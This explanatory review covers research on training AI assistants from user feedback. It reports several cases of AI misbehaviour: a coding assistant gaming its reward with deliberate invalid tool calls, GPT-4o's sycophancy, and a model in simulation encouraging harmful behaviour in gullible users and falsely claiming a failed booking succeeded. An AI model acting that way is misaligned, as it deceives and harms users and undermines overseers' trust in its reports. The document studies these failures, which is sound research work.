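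Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations from LMSYS and WildChat. More than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained feedback. Naous and colleagues, using a language model, found praise or criticism in only about 15% of WildChat follow-ups. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since Liu and colleagues also count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback.

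Two of these researchers labeled some of the same conversations and agreed fairly well. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for which kind. Automatic labeling was much less accurate. With the researchers' improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in full conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a similar problem in 2024. Only 58 of the 134 passages their program extracted were correct. They then used the program to collect about 174,000 examples.

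### Training on conversation logs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on replies that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the originals had no training as assistants, so almost any set of decent replies might have helped.

Liu and colleagues found problems with this approach. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some LMSYS users praised a model for agreeing to do something harmful. The researchers also trained Vicuna 7B, an older chat model, toward praised LMSYS replies and away from criticized ones. Its score did not change on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has long, detailed requests.

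They also tried using the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each criticized reply, either from scratch or using the user's complaint, and they then trained two small models on the rewrites. The table shows the results with WildChat data.

| Model and benchmark | Rewrites from scratch | Rewrites using the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
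| Vicuna 7B, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved responses to short questions but worsened responses to detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely. If so, the models learned to guess what users had left unsaid, then kept guessing even when users had fully explained what they wanted. That would be a modest example of a misapplied interpretation, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

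Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such studies underestimate feedback because language models are poor judges of it. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve the answers. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while a larger model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. Feedback from real conversations raised the rates from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for the larger one. But when only the version written with real feedback fixed the problem, a strong judge model preferred that version just 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the larger one.

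The result with planted errors is convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong and human checks agreed closely with the automatic ones (kappa 0.81). For real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. The study also tests something different from Liu and colleagues' training experiment. A complaint can help a model fix the reply it refers to without helping it answer the next person's request.

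A user's feedback often shouldn't teach the model anything about what the next person wants. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and later say it should be vegan. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback, excluding praise, should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Training a shared assistant on the rest would teach it to interpret everyone's request according to one person's wishes.

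Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labels altogether. Their method compares how probable each piece of a reply was before and after the model sees the user's next message o:

A = log [ P(piece | conversation, o) / P(piece | conversation) ]

Training makes a piece more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects, training makes the superfluous words less likely. After training on 14,000 conversations, a Qwen model with eight billion weights improved on all five benchmark measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on one measure but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

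This is more encouraging than Liu and colleagues' results. But the same model interprets the feedback and writes the reply. If it already interprets a polite "that's fine" as approval, the method will reinforce the draft that disappointed the user. Benchmarks with explicit instructions are unlikely to reveal this error.

### Learning from live users

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) reports an early success in a setting where feedback was much easier to interpret. A person and an agent played a game in which they collected matching cards. The person typed instructions, watched the agent carry them out and could press a positive or negative button at any time. After each round of games, the researchers retrained the agent on all the data so far and used it in the next round.

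They wrote the rule that turned button presses into rewards:

1. Each positive press counts as +1 and each negative press as −1.
2. A press applies to the action on screen 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for reaction time.
3. An action's reward is the sign of its total.
4. An action without a reward can take one from the next rewarded action, up to eight steps later.

The last step, with a few exceptions for common errors, raised the share of actions with a reward from 63.1% to 82.2%. About 7% of the rewards were wrong. Over 11 rounds, the agent's accuracy in following instructions rose by 15.4 percentage points, according to people who reviewed the games afterwards. The researchers retested the first and last versions to separate the agent's progress from the users' growing skill at instructing it.

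These users had little reason to be polite or vague, because they could see every action, shared a score with the agent, and knew that their feedback would train it. Later systems have had to learn from less convenient signals. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), a model inferred feedback from the rest of a conversation and learned from it over a long deployment with people, again in a controlled task.

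Commercial systems now learn from live users on a much larger scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant from Cursor that can be updated every five hours based on how users respond. In a live comparison, its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The assistant also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. It made invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers were discarding examples with invalid calls. It also avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which usually suggest that an assistant is unsure what the user wants but here also let it avoid a penalty.

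Meta tried training its chatbot on the heart reactions that users can give to its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

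The goodbyes arose because people often gave a heart to close a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this pattern correctly, but the pattern was a poor guide to what users wanted.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

Politeness can do more damage when a system has to decide which reactions show success. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small shopping agents that trained every night on the attempts their customers seemed to like. A separate model, trained on reactions from other kinds of conversation, used the customers' messages to select those attempts.

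One customer wanted loafers, and the agent bought nothing. The customer replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reply the top score, with 92% confidence. On the first night, three of the five agents learned from between one and three such replies. Their scores fell from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. The other two agents reached 55 and 57.

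This is close to the mechanism in the cover letter example, since a learned interpretation counted a polite user's disappointment as approval. But the collapsed agents mostly stopped buying anything, which looks more like a capability failure than the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal. The customers were also simulated, and Kongsilp had designed some of them to be polite.

A later reader first asked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier reader. It still failed in a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for failed work, so although the reader understood them correctly, 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. After training, the larger of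 two agents completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Agents trained only on true successes also got worse, falling to 13%, so bad feedback was not the only cause.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

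OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

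Tests before the release did not stop it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The user trials measured thumbs ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up would tend to do well on them, just as assistants in Suh and colleagues' experiments scored well with the judges that had trained them.

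The account is valuable because it comes from the company that trained the model. But OpenAI calls it an early assessment and gives no results for the same update without the new reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated this kind of reward in an experiment. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, toward conversations that simulated users rated highly and away from those they rated poorly.

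In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when it encouraged the harmful behavior, while the others rewarded sound advice. Background descriptions presented gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and to give the rest appropriate advice. This happened even when the model was not told that the gameable users were gullible.

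In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error led to poor ratings. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, and they did not change at all for the model trained with 2% gameable users.

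These were simulations, and the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into them. The results show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so.

### Misreading or following the reward?

The reward explains these models' behavior better than a misunderstanding of what their users wanted. A model that had honestly misread its users should not harm the kinds of user that trained it, but in Williams and colleagues' experiment those were the users the model harmed. It gave other users sound advice, so it was capable of doing so. Misunderstanding a user also doesn't explain why a model would falsely report that a booking had succeeded.

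The case is less certain for GPT-4o. Its new ratings came from ChatGPT users, so there was no obvious change of training partner, and OpenAI says ratings can favor the kind of flattery the model produced. But the model might have learned from raters that anyone sharing a business plan wants encouragement, then misapplied this to users who wanted criticism. In that case, both explanations would be partly right.

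Logs could separate them if they contained more than the conversation and its rating.

| What to record | If the assistant misread the user | If it followed the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The user's goal, from a source other than the rating | The reply fits a different goal | The reply earns approval even where it works against the goal |
| The assistant's estimate of the goal before it replied | Wrong | Often right |
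| Replies after the user states the goal plainly | They improve | They keep the features that earn good ratings |
| Replies from versions trained with and without the user ratings | The error can remain without that reward | The error shrinks without that reward |

No single entry in a log of the assistant's stated beliefs would show whether it had made an honest mistake, and the log needs independent evidence beside it. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading the user's description. The reasoning had shifted to support whatever earned high ratings, but someone who saw only that reasoning might conclude that the model had made an honest mistake.

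### What the logs leave out

Public collections of conversations such as WildChat and LMSYS contain users' messages but seldom show what the users wanted. Cursor can observe whether an edit stays in the code, which is better evidence of what the user wanted than a thank-you message. But a user may keep a poor edit because they haven't noticed the problem.

Dissatisfied users may also leave without complaining. Suppose 100 people receive a bad draft, and 40 complain while 20 leave. If the next version is so discouraging that half of those who would have complained leave instead, complaints will fall from 40 to 20. A developer who counts only complaints will think the assistant has improved, and the next round of training will contain fewer examples of what went wrong.

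Users who stay differ in how readily they give feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore treats liking a reply and showing it through an action such as copying as separate events. For example, if half of readers like a piece of code and 60% of those copy it, the copying rate is 30%. If 90% like an encouraging message and 5% of those copy it, the rate is 4.5%, so the raw rates make the less popular reply look far better.

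More measurement can recover some information from quiet users. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people as they read replies. Using these data raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting their preferences from 55% to 64%, so more than a third of its predictions were still wrong.

Researchers' labels are also interpretations of feedback, and they can be wrong. The large model that labeled reactions for Kongsilp's improved reader labeled about half of the politely unhappy ones as approval, even though it had written them itself to express dissatisfaction. With real users, nobody has a record of what each reaction was meant to express, so an assistant that makes the same mistake as the labeler will appear to have understood.

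## Ways to detect and correct a wrong interpretation

An assistant that writes a bad letter may have misread its user or lacked the skill to write a better one. An experimenter can tell which by keeping the user's goal fixed and changing only how the user expresses it.

### A test with one goal and two styles

Suppose two users want short cover letters, and the assistant gives them the same two-page draft for the same job advertisement. One user is direct and replies, "It's too long." The other is indirect and replies, "It's very thorough." Only the wording of the feedback differs. The assistant then writes each user a letter for a second job. If its training partners used "thorough" as praise, the indirect user's second letter may be as long as the first, or longer.

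The experimenter needs to measure separately whether the assistant infers the right goal and whether it can carry that goal out. To measure inference, they can copy the conversation after the feedback and, in the copy, ask the assistant to assign probabilities to a list of possible goals, such as shorter, more detailed, warmer or more formal letters. Asking in the original conversation might prompt the assistant to reconsider. To measure execution, they start another conversation in which the user explicitly asks for half a page. Because an assistant may not act on the estimate it states, judges who don't know the goal also read the letters from the main test and decide which goal each one serves best.

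| Letters when the user states the goal | Letters after indirect feedback | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Skillfully serve the goal a training partner would have had | Pursuit of a wrong goal |
| Good | Serve no consistent goal | Failure to work out any goal |
| Poor | Poor by the standard of every goal on the list | Capability failure |

To make a convincing case for the first row, the experimenter should use the training conversations to predict in advance which wrong goal the assistant will choose. If most partners who wrote "very thorough" wanted detail, the assistant's errors should favor detail. With four goals on the list, an assistant that guessed at random among the three wrong ones would choose detail in only about a third of its errors.

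The test is stronger with a second assistant, trained the same way except that its partners said "thorough" about letters they found too long. If the problem is interpretation, each assistant should do better with users who give feedback the way its own partners did. An assistant that simply writes better would do better with both kinds of user. If the problem is interpretation, adding a sentence about the user's feedback style to the prompt should also remove most of the error, as in the test for goal misgeneralization based on Shah and colleagues' definition.

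The indirect feedback also has to contain enough information to identify the user's goal. If the user's own friends can't tell that "very thorough" was a complaint, we can't reasonably expect the assistant to. An experimenter could assign goals to real people, collect their messages, ask their friends to guess the goals, and use the friends' accuracy as a realistic upper limit for the assistant's.

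This kind of error is harder to find in a deployed assistant because its confidence can be right on average but wrong for users with a rare style. A developer would have to check each user separately, comparing the assistant's estimates with later evidence, such as whether the user rewrote the letter.

### Inferring the style along with the goal

An assistant can treat the user's style as a second unknown. With g for the goal, s for the style and f for the feedback, and with goals and styles unrelated, Bayes' rule gives

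P(g, s | f) ∝ p(g) · q(s) · P(f | g, s)

Summing these probabilities over all styles gives the probability of each goal, and summing them over all goals gives the probability of each style. The assistant in the original example already did this when 5% of partners had the indirect style. It recovered slowly because it never found out whether the user was satisfied, so it had to infer both the goal and the style from the same replies.

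A reply to a draft that is clearly bad tells the assistant much more about style. Suppose a draft names the wrong employer, which any applicant would mind, and the user answers "that's fine." A dissatisfied user writes "fine" with probability 0.1 if they have the common style and 0.6 if they have the indirect one. The probability that this user is indirect therefore rises from 5% to

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

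If the user complains instead, it falls to about 2%. The table shows how this calibration changes what "fine" means when the user later says it about an ordinary draft.

| Known errors that the user called "fine" | Probability of indirect style | Odds of satisfaction after one later "fine" | Odds after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6.2 to 1 | 41 to 1 |
| 1 | 24% | 3.1 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

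The assistant should offer a new draft when the odds are below 5 to 1. With one known error, it offers a new draft after a single "fine" but still leaves the letter alone after three in a row. With two known errors, it offers a new draft in both cases.

The calculation assumes that the user noticed the error. If half of all users overlook the wrong name and are happy with the draft, people with the common style will write "fine" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The probability for people with the indirect style is the same, 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45, so the reply is no evidence of style either way. Even if only one user in five overlooks the error, the probability of the indirect style rises to just 11%. Calibration therefore works best with errors that the user has clearly seen. An assistant shouldn't plant errors for this purpose, but it can learn from a failed test in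 a coding task or from a paragraph that the user called fine and then rewrote.

Loftin and colleagues' algorithm for inferring a trainer's strategy relies on a similar idea. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, the conference paper that introduced it, lists expectation maximization among its methods. This standard procedure alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to them. A few explicit rewards can show which actions are right. The algorithm can then work out what silence means from the trainer's silences after other actions, and so learn from further silences. But Loftin and colleagues note that trainers may change strategy in response to how the agent behaves.

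That possibility is a problem for joint inference in general. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that learn how people depart from optimal behavior assume that each person's behavior stays fixed over time. But somebody who is polite about the first draft may be blunt by the fifth. An assistant could allow for this by giving recent replies more weight, though it would then need more replies to be sure.

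Different kinds of feedback from one person can also help to interpret each other. *MAVRL* (2026) presents a method that learns one reward function from several types of feedback, along with a separate model of how each type depends on that reward. If a user's edits clearly show that they prefer short letters, the method could in principle use this to learn how the same user's ratings relate to length. However, it fits only one model for each type of feedback. To handle the polite user, it would need a separate model for each type of feedback from each person, and few users provide enough feedback for that.

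### Personalization from a few choices

Developers already build systems that adapt to individuals from very little data, but the recent methods mostly learn what a person likes and leave out how that person signals it. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, used meta-learning to predict which of two replies a person would choose. They score a reply y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y)

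Everyone shares the scoring functions φ₁ and φ₂, and only the weights w₁ and w₂ vary by person. In the inner loop, the method starts from shared weights and adjusts them in one step based on the person's own choices. In the outer loop, training improves the starting weights and the scoring functions so that this one step works well, with extra emphasis on people whose choices are hard to predict.

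The same Boltzmann rule then turns everyone's scores into choices. If an annotator picks the letter that took more skill to write because they understood the question that way, the method can only record a preference for skill. Cai and colleagues compared their method with several others, including LoRe, which also gives each person weights over shared scoring functions, and SynthesizeMe, which uses a language model to write a description of the person based on past choices. Such a description could in principle mention a habit like understatement, but a list of chosen replies offers little evidence of how someone phrases a complaint.

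The benefits were small even for preferences. On data from 1,287 PRISM participants, with about six conversations each, the method predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a model that ignored who was choosing. Part of that gain came from a newer underlying reward model. With the older one, which most of the alternatives used, the method predicted 64.9% correctly.

For the tenth of participants with the worst results, accuracy was about 38%, which is below chance. These people could signal differently, but the low scores could also be bad luck, because each person had few test items. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test choices, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%. Researchers could test this by collecting many more choices from the same people and checking whether the errors persist.

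### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask what the user wants. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a language model to ask better questions. They define the value of a question a, after a conversation h, as

V(a | h) = E[ max E(U | h, a, o) ] − max E(U | h)

Here U is the user's benefit, o is the answer, and each maximum is over the results the assistant could produce. The first term is the best expected benefit after hearing the answer, averaged over possible answers, and the second is the best expected benefit without asking. A question therefore has value only if some answer would change what the assistant does.

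The assistant had to write a description from which another program would generate an image. For each training example, the researchers took a very detailed description of a photograph, hid between 1 and 15 of its details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user with access to the full description answered questions about it but never volunteered anything. The reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

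With a patient simulated user and one question per hidden detail, the assistant recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14% before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better rather than guessing better.

The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate reference images in 456 rounds, half with the original assistant and half with the trained one. Participants wrote their own requests and could stop answering at any time. On average, conversations with the trained assistant improved the final description's match to the reference about twice as much as conversations with the original. People also answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, 2.81 per round compared with 4.90, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. Its questions and their answers were both longer, though, so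 people didn't write less.

The simulated users behaved differently. The impatient ones stopped at a random point, regardless of the quality of the questions. When the assistant could decide how much to ask, training made it ask the simulated users more, because the original assistant rarely asked anything. The comparison with the human study is imperfect, since there the assistant always had another question and only the person could end the exchange. Still, Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have communicated what matters, which their model of impatience did not allow for.

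If so, stopping is also feedback. A person who stops after two questions may be satisfied that the assistant has understood, or may be tired of the questions. Simulated users in training stopped at random or not at all, so the assistant had no incentive to learn to tell these two reasons apart.

### Interpreting the answer

The questions in this study mostly concerned visible facts, such as the color of a car, and participants could look at the picture while answering. The meaning of other answers depends more on who gives them. Pranav M R and colleagues quote an example by Rosalind Picard in which Arthur and Beth both talk about a "city scene," but Arthur imagines skyscrapers and smog while Beth imagines landscaped greenery and colorful people. If an assistant asked either of them what to put in the background and the answer was "a city scene," it would still have to work out what that meant.

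The answer to a question about satisfaction can have the same problem as the original feedback. Suppose a new user has said "fine" once, and the assistant asks, "Are you happy with it?" A user who is disappointed and indirect has a 60% chance of answering "fine" again. That answer would raise the assistant's odds in favor of satisfaction from 6 to 1 to 22 to 1, making it more confident in its mistake.

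The question still helps on average. If a needless draft counts as a loss of 1 and leaving a disappointed user with a bad letter counts as a loss of 5, the expected loss after the first "fine" is 0.69. A completely reliable answer would reduce it to zero, but an answer in the user's usual style reduces it only to 0.33, so the need to interpret the answer roughly halves the value of asking. Most of the remaining benefit goes to people with the common style, who will usually admit that they are unhappy.

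The assistant may get a more candid answer from a polite user by asking a different question. If it asks "Which paragraph would you change first?", the user can criticize the draft without having to volunteer the criticism. If it asks the user to choose between two drafts, "fine" no longer answers the question. But a satisfied user might name a paragraph just to be helpful. The assistant has to learn how people answer each kind of question, and it may again have learned this from partners who answer differently from this user.

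### Feedback open to reinterpretation

In the calibration example, the assistant also reinterprets old feedback. Suppose the user said "fine" about a letter last week, and the assistant put the odds that the user liked it at 6.2 to 1. After the user calls two obvious errors "fine," the assistant lowers those odds to about even, and it might reasonably offer to revise the letter.

Abram Demski, in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), argues that AI systems need this ability in a much more general form. His starting point is that no feedback is perfect, and neither is any rule for learning from it. He proposes several requirements, of which three matter most here:

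- **Uncertain feedback:** people can express how sure they are. A user might say, "I think it's fine, but I only skimmed it."
- **Reinterpretable feedback:** the system can revise what it takes past feedback to mean, because people's errors may be systematic.
- **Process-level feedback:** people can object to how the system reached a conclusion, even when they can't fault the conclusion itself. For example, a user could tell the assistant to stop treating silence as approval.

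With joint inference, a system can reinterpret feedback using only the styles that its designer or training supplied. Demski wants a system that could also learn that its list of styles was wrong, or that it should not think in terms of styles at all.

One objection is that this leads to a regress. If the assistant learns the meaning of comments from further feedback, it has to interpret that feedback too. A user might explain, "When I say fine, I usually mean it needs work," and the assistant must decide how often "usually" is. If the assistant asks whether the letter needs work this time, the user might say no out of politeness. We could add a level where the assistant learns to interpret explanations, and another above that, but no one can give feedback on an endless series of levels.

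Demski accepts that people can give explicit feedback at only a limited number of levels, so he argues that what the assistant learns at one level must carry over to the others. If the assistant discovers that a user softens criticism of letters, it should expect the same user to soften criticism of its interpretations. A general lesson, such as being wary of evidence from people who want to please, could apply at every level, so a limited amount of feedback might inform them all.

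This is a reasonable answer to the problem of quantity, and people seem to learn this way. However, sharing spreads mistakes as easily as insights. For example, an assistant that wrongly concludes that a user always speaks plainly will also take that user's explanations at face value. The system also needs some initial way to interpret its first feedback, and a bad one could lead it to dismiss every later correction. Demski suggests that the system could keep all its feedback and periodically start again, first reading everything with the original interpretation and then rereading it with each improved one. Early conclusions then couldn't permanently shut out later evidence, although the original interpretation would still influence every restart.

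The proposal remains a list of requirements. Demski says his attempt at a concrete algorithm did not achieve reinterpretable feedback. He also says it is unclear how a system should update its beliefs when its hypotheses include judgments about which hypotheses to trust.

### Assuming that someone is trying to communicate

In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggests that the system instead assume from the start that a person chose their words to convey something. In his example, Alice has one of three objects and wants Bob to know which. She tells him "My object is red," which literally fits both a triangle and a circle. Suppose she could also have sent a message that fits only the circle. Bob can then reason that she would have sent that message if she had the circle, so she must have the triangle.

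Formally, Bob begins with P₀(X | M), the probability of each meaning X given the literal content of message M. He then repeatedly updates it:

Pₖ₊₁(X | M) ∝ P₀(X | M) × the probability that M is the best message for conveying X to a listener who believes Pₖ

In Wentworth's example, the result soon stops changing. The calculation resembles the one behind Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot, but Wentworth applies the idea more widely. An AI could treat even its own source code as a message from its programmers, and correct a bug by working out what they had meant. If its initial model of people is accurate enough, the AI might converge on what the programmers intended. Wentworth calls the set of initial models that are accurate enough a "basin of convergence."

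This assumption helps with the indirect user in our example. That user praises good work warmly, so an assistant that considers why they wrote "fine" and not "lovely" has reason to suspect disappointment. But it would draw the same conclusion about a reserved person for whom "fine" is high praise. Wentworth points out that the assumption alone is compatible with many codes. Any mapping that respects the literal content would work if Alice and Bob had agreed on it. A user and an assistant that have never met have no such agreement.

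The assumption also fails when the user is trying to hide something. Someone who says "that's fine" to avoid an awkward conversation does not want the assistant to detect their disappointment, even though they would like a better letter.

Wentworth writes that his idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment," since it still requires a good enough model of how people communicate. Demski objected that it builds in one particular model of communication, which the system may never get beyond. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory showing that the system could. His proposal therefore gives the system somewhere to start but no proven way to correct a bad start. Demski's proposal requires that everything be open to correction, without establishing how the correction would work.

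### Varied partners and literal interpretation

Training with more varied partners is a more practical remedy, and it works best combined with calibration. In the original example, about a third of the training partners would need to use the indirect style before three "fine"s led the assistant to offer another draft. If the user has already called one known error "fine," about 7% is enough, and after two such errors, just over 1% is enough. So a developer doesn't need to match the mix of styles among real users very closely, as long as each style appears in training and users give the assistant chances to recognize it.

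The simulated partners have to meet some conditions for the assistant to learn this. Each partner should keep the same style throughout a conversation, or the assistant can learn only what "fine" means on average. Styles should also vary independently of goals. If all the indirect partners want formal letters, the assistant may learn to write formally for anyone who hints. Finally, some conversations should show what the partner thought of an earlier draft, so that the assistant benefits from comparing this with what the partner wrote about it.

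Training with varied users may help little if they vary in the wrong way. Pranav M R and colleagues trained one assistant with patient simulated users and another with impatient ones, then tested both with impatient users. The assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the other, so training with the same kind of user gave no clear advantage. Both kinds of user gave equally plain answers and differed only in when they stopped, so this result is weak evidence about partners who mean different things by the same words. Suh and colleagues' results with simulators fitted to real users suggest that developers should base partners' styles on real people where they can.

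An assistant can interpret feedback literally without knowing the user's style, but Milli and Dragan's theorem in favor of literal interpretation does not cover users who communicate indirectly. In the example, the mistake is taking "that's fine" literally. Literal interpretation works much better for explicit requests, which an assistant should generally trust more than its own guesses about hints.

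A more cautious assistant would draw weaker conclusions from vague feedback. Suppose each "fine" doubles the assistant's estimate of the odds that the user is satisfied, instead of multiplying them by 8. The assistant will then offer new drafts after the first and second "fine" and stop after the third, when the odds reach 8 to 1. The extra drafts will annoy the many users who were happy with the letter. With a disappointed user who speaks indirectly, the assistant still moves toward the wrong conclusion, but more slowly, and the two extra drafts give the user more chances to say something less ambiguous.
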